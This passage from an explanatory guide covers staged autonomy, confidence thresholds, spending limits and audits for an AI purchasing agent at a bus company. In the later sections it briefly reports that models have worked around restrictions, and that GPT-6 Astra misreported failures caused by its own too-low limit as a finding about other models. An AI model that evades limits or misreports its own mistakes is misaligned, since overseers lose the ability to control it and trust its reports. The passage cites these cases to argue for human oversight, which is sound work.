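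Past orders are weaker evidence of how the agent will perform when the suppliers change. A new supplier may quote prices per box of ten where the old ones quoted them per piece, and even many correct orders from the old catalogues don't show that the agent will notice the difference. The company should treat the new supplier's orders as untested until it has checked enough of them. Existing suppliers may also change how they quote once they learn that nobody reads the orders.

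Feng and colleagues propose a formal version of this idea, in which an outside body certifies the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. The certificate would apply to the agent's technical specification and operating environment, so the agent would need a new assessment if either changed substantially. A company can apply the same rule internally by recording the model version, prompt and list of suppliers with each test result.

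### Referring uncertain orders to a buyer

The company can require human approval for only some ordinary orders. It can have the agent give each order a confidence score from 0 to 1 and refer orders that score below a threshold to the buyer. It then needs to decide where to set the threshold.

One method, *conformal risk control*, sets the threshold so that the error rate stays within a chosen limit. The company takes a sample of orders with known correct answers and counts those the model got wrong that score above a possible threshold. It adds one to that count, in case the model gets the next order wrong, and divides by the sample size plus one. If the result is within the limit, the threshold is safe to use.

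Suppose the company has checked 999 orders, found ten of them wrong, and wants no more than 0.5% of orders to be both wrong and unreviewed.

| Threshold | Orders placed alone | Wrong orders among them | Orders referred | Bound on unreviewed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 1 | 199 | 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 900 | 2 | 99 | 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3% |
| 0.90 | 949 | 4 | 50 | 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5% |
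| No referral | 999 | 10 | 0 | 11 ÷ 1,000 = 1.1% |

A threshold of 0.90 meets the limit with the fewest referrals. Six of the 50 referred orders (12%) are wrong. Reviewing one order costs $9 and prevents an average loss of $10.80 (12% × 60% × $150), so the review is just worthwhile. At 0.95, the company would refer another 49 orders to find two more errors, and those reviews would cost more than they saved.

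The bound holds even if the confidence score is inaccurate. If the agent is as confident about its wrong orders as about its correct ones, the method sets a high threshold and refers nearly every order to a person. A score that better separates correct orders from wrong ones leaves fewer for people to review. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some ability to detect its own uncertainty, though Anthropic adds that it may not be asking at the right moments.

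The bound relies on the strong assumption that future orders resemble the checked ones as if they had all been shuffled together. A new supplier or a new model breaks this assumption. The daily groups break it too, because orders from the same day share their errors, so the company should spread its sample over as many days as possible and treat the bound as approximate. The bound also holds only on average across samples. Some samples will contain unusually few errors, and the thresholds they produce will let through more errors than the limit allows.

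The company can apply the same method to money instead of errors. It totals the losses from the wrong orders above the threshold, adds the largest loss a single order could cause, and divides by 1,000. If brake parts are included, the largest loss is $50,000, which adds $50 per order to the bound and makes it useless. If the company excludes them and no other order can lose more than $1,000, the largest loss adds only $1. Limiting the loss from a single order therefore tightens the bound more than thousands of extra tests would.

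### Widening the agent's authority in stages

Lio's customers gave their agents more authority by letting them make higher-value purchases. The bus company could instead require evidence before each increase in authority, and decide in advance what would make it reverse an increase.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Limits enforced outside the model | Time to reverse a mistake | Trigger for stepping back |
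|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Acceptable results on 300 old orders | The agent can read the files but can't place orders | None needed, since the agent buys nothing | More errors than the buyer makes |
| Approval of each action | 60 days in parallel with no more errors than the buyer makes | The ordering system releases an order only after the buyer logs in and approves it | Until the buyer approves | More than 3% of orders wrong in a month |
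| Review by exception | A measured catch rate for the buyer and a threshold set on 999 checked orders | $1,000 an order, $20,000 a day, listed suppliers only; brake and steering parts go to the buyer | Free cancellation for 24 hours | Three errors in 50 audited orders, or the same error three times in a day |
| Autonomy with random audits | A year of audits that puts the error rate below 2%, and fewer than 10% of referred orders wrong | The same, with brake and steering parts barred and payment only after a depot confirms delivery | Free returns for 30 days | The same, or any single loss above $5,000 |

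During parallel running, the buyer orders as usual without seeing the agent's choices, and someone else compares the two. If the buyer saw the agent's choices first, the two would tend to agree, and the company would learn less about either. The comparison also shows how often the buyer makes mistakes, which the company needs to know to judge whether an agent that gets 1% of orders wrong is better or worse than the buyer.

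In the approval stage, the company measures how many planted errors the buyer catches and records which of the agent's real errors get through. A low catch rate means the company has already been relying on the agent more than it realised, and it doesn't justify removing the limits.

The ordering system should enforce the limits, because models can work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its models did so, all with minimal real-world impact. The agent should have no password that lets it change a limit, add a supplier or mark a delivery as received. Like the profit check for negotiated contracts, these rules are simple enough for an ordinary program to enforce. The daily limit of $20,000 leaves some room above the company's usual $15,000, and the agent that kept ordering the same $900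 part could place at most 22 orders a day under it.

The time a company has to reverse a mistake depends on its suppliers, so the company has to negotiate this period before it removes human approval. The period must also be long enough for someone to notice the mistake. A 24-hour cancellation period helps if the company audits orders on the day the agent places them, but not if it audits them at the end of the month.

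With five random audits a day, the company checks 50 orders every two weeks. If the agent's error rate stays at 1% and the errors are independent, three or more errors will turn up by chance in about one of every 72 two-week periods, or about once every three years. If the rate jumps to 5%, the trigger has a 46% chance of going off in the first two weeks and a 71% chance within four. This delay would be unacceptable for brake pads, but it is acceptable for filters, where the extra errors cost about $285 a day until the trigger goes off.

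The company also has to be able to restore human approval in practice. At the review-by-exception stage, the buyer handles about five orders a day, roughly half of them for brake and steering parts. Approving all 50 again would take seven and a half hours a day. If the company has moved the buyer to other work by then, nobody will be free to review the orders when the trigger for restoring approval is met. The company could instead stop the agent and order only urgent parts until someone finds the fault. Claude Code similarly returns the task to the user after its automated check has blocked the agent repeatedly.

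Most of the savings come from review by exception, which cuts the cost of approving ordinary orders from $102,600 a year to about $5,100. Ending referrals as well would save that $5,100 but let through errors worth about $6,200. This company would therefore lose money by ending referrals, unless the agent improved enough that fewer than 10% of the referred orders were wrong. A company that needs parts at night, when no buyer is at work, would have a stronger reason to end them.

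### The general case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) opposes full autonomy in principle, arguing that risks to people grow as users give up more control. It is mainly concerned with agents that can write and run their own code beyond the limits people have set. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) opposes systems that can develop their own objectives. The bus company's agent does neither, even at the last stage, because it can't change its limits and people choose what it is for.

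The claim that risk rises with each step still applies, because when the company stops approving ordinary orders, it accepts about $10,600 a year in errors that the buyer would have caught. That is reasonable if the company bears the whole loss. But the $50,000 for a brake error covers only idle buses, not injuries to passengers before anyone found the fault. A formula that counts only the company's own losses would lead to too little review wherever other people bear the harm, as customers do when sellers' agents keep prices high. The company has to add those losses to the formula or require approval for such orders regardless of cost.

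Mitchell and colleagues also point to nuclear false alarms. In 1980, American computers wrongly reported that Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The case is a good argument for human control where one mistake could be catastrophic and no amount of testing could show that the risk is low enough. It also shows that human control depends on having separate evidence to consult, which a buyer who sees only the agent's summary of a brake order does not have.

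People may also lose the skill to step in. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* traces this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which observed that automation leaves people to handle its failures while taking away the practice they need to do so. The bus company's buyer would keep some practice by handling brake parts and uncertain orders. Under full autonomy the buyer would lose even the uncertain orders, so the company might have the buyer place a few ordinary orders each week without the agent's help. The company could also use these orders to get new results to compare with the agent's.

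The argument therefore supports permanent human approval for some orders, but doesn't show that approval protects people in every case. If a reviewer catches one error in twenty, human approval may improve safety less than a spending limit, a cancellation period and five careful audits a day.

### Models that fall short of staff

Tests by the research organisation Epoch AI give a more practical reason for doubt. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. An October round used 11 tasks, including graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

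In that round, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes this as still a failure, because a person would have to find and fix every mistake. Similarly, a purchase order with the right part, price and address but the wrong quantity meets three of four requirements, and the company still has to return the goods.

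The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgment. Ordering a filter for a known bus is much closer to a clearly defined task, so Epoch's result doesn't rule out ending approval for ordinary orders. The result is stronger evidence against letting the same agent choose a new supplier or redesign the stock policy because it has handled filters well. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has since partly automated that work. It based that decision on results for the task itself. General scores would have been a poor guide, since the same model produced a cluttered mess when asked for a more demanding graphic.

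When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment on other models, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models, although its own mistake had caused them. An agent that evaluated its own orders could make the same kind of error, for instance by blaming a supplier for a return when it had ordered the wrong part. The bus company should therefore have people decide which orders were wrong, using the vehicle records and the returned goods, and let the agent see the results only afterwards.
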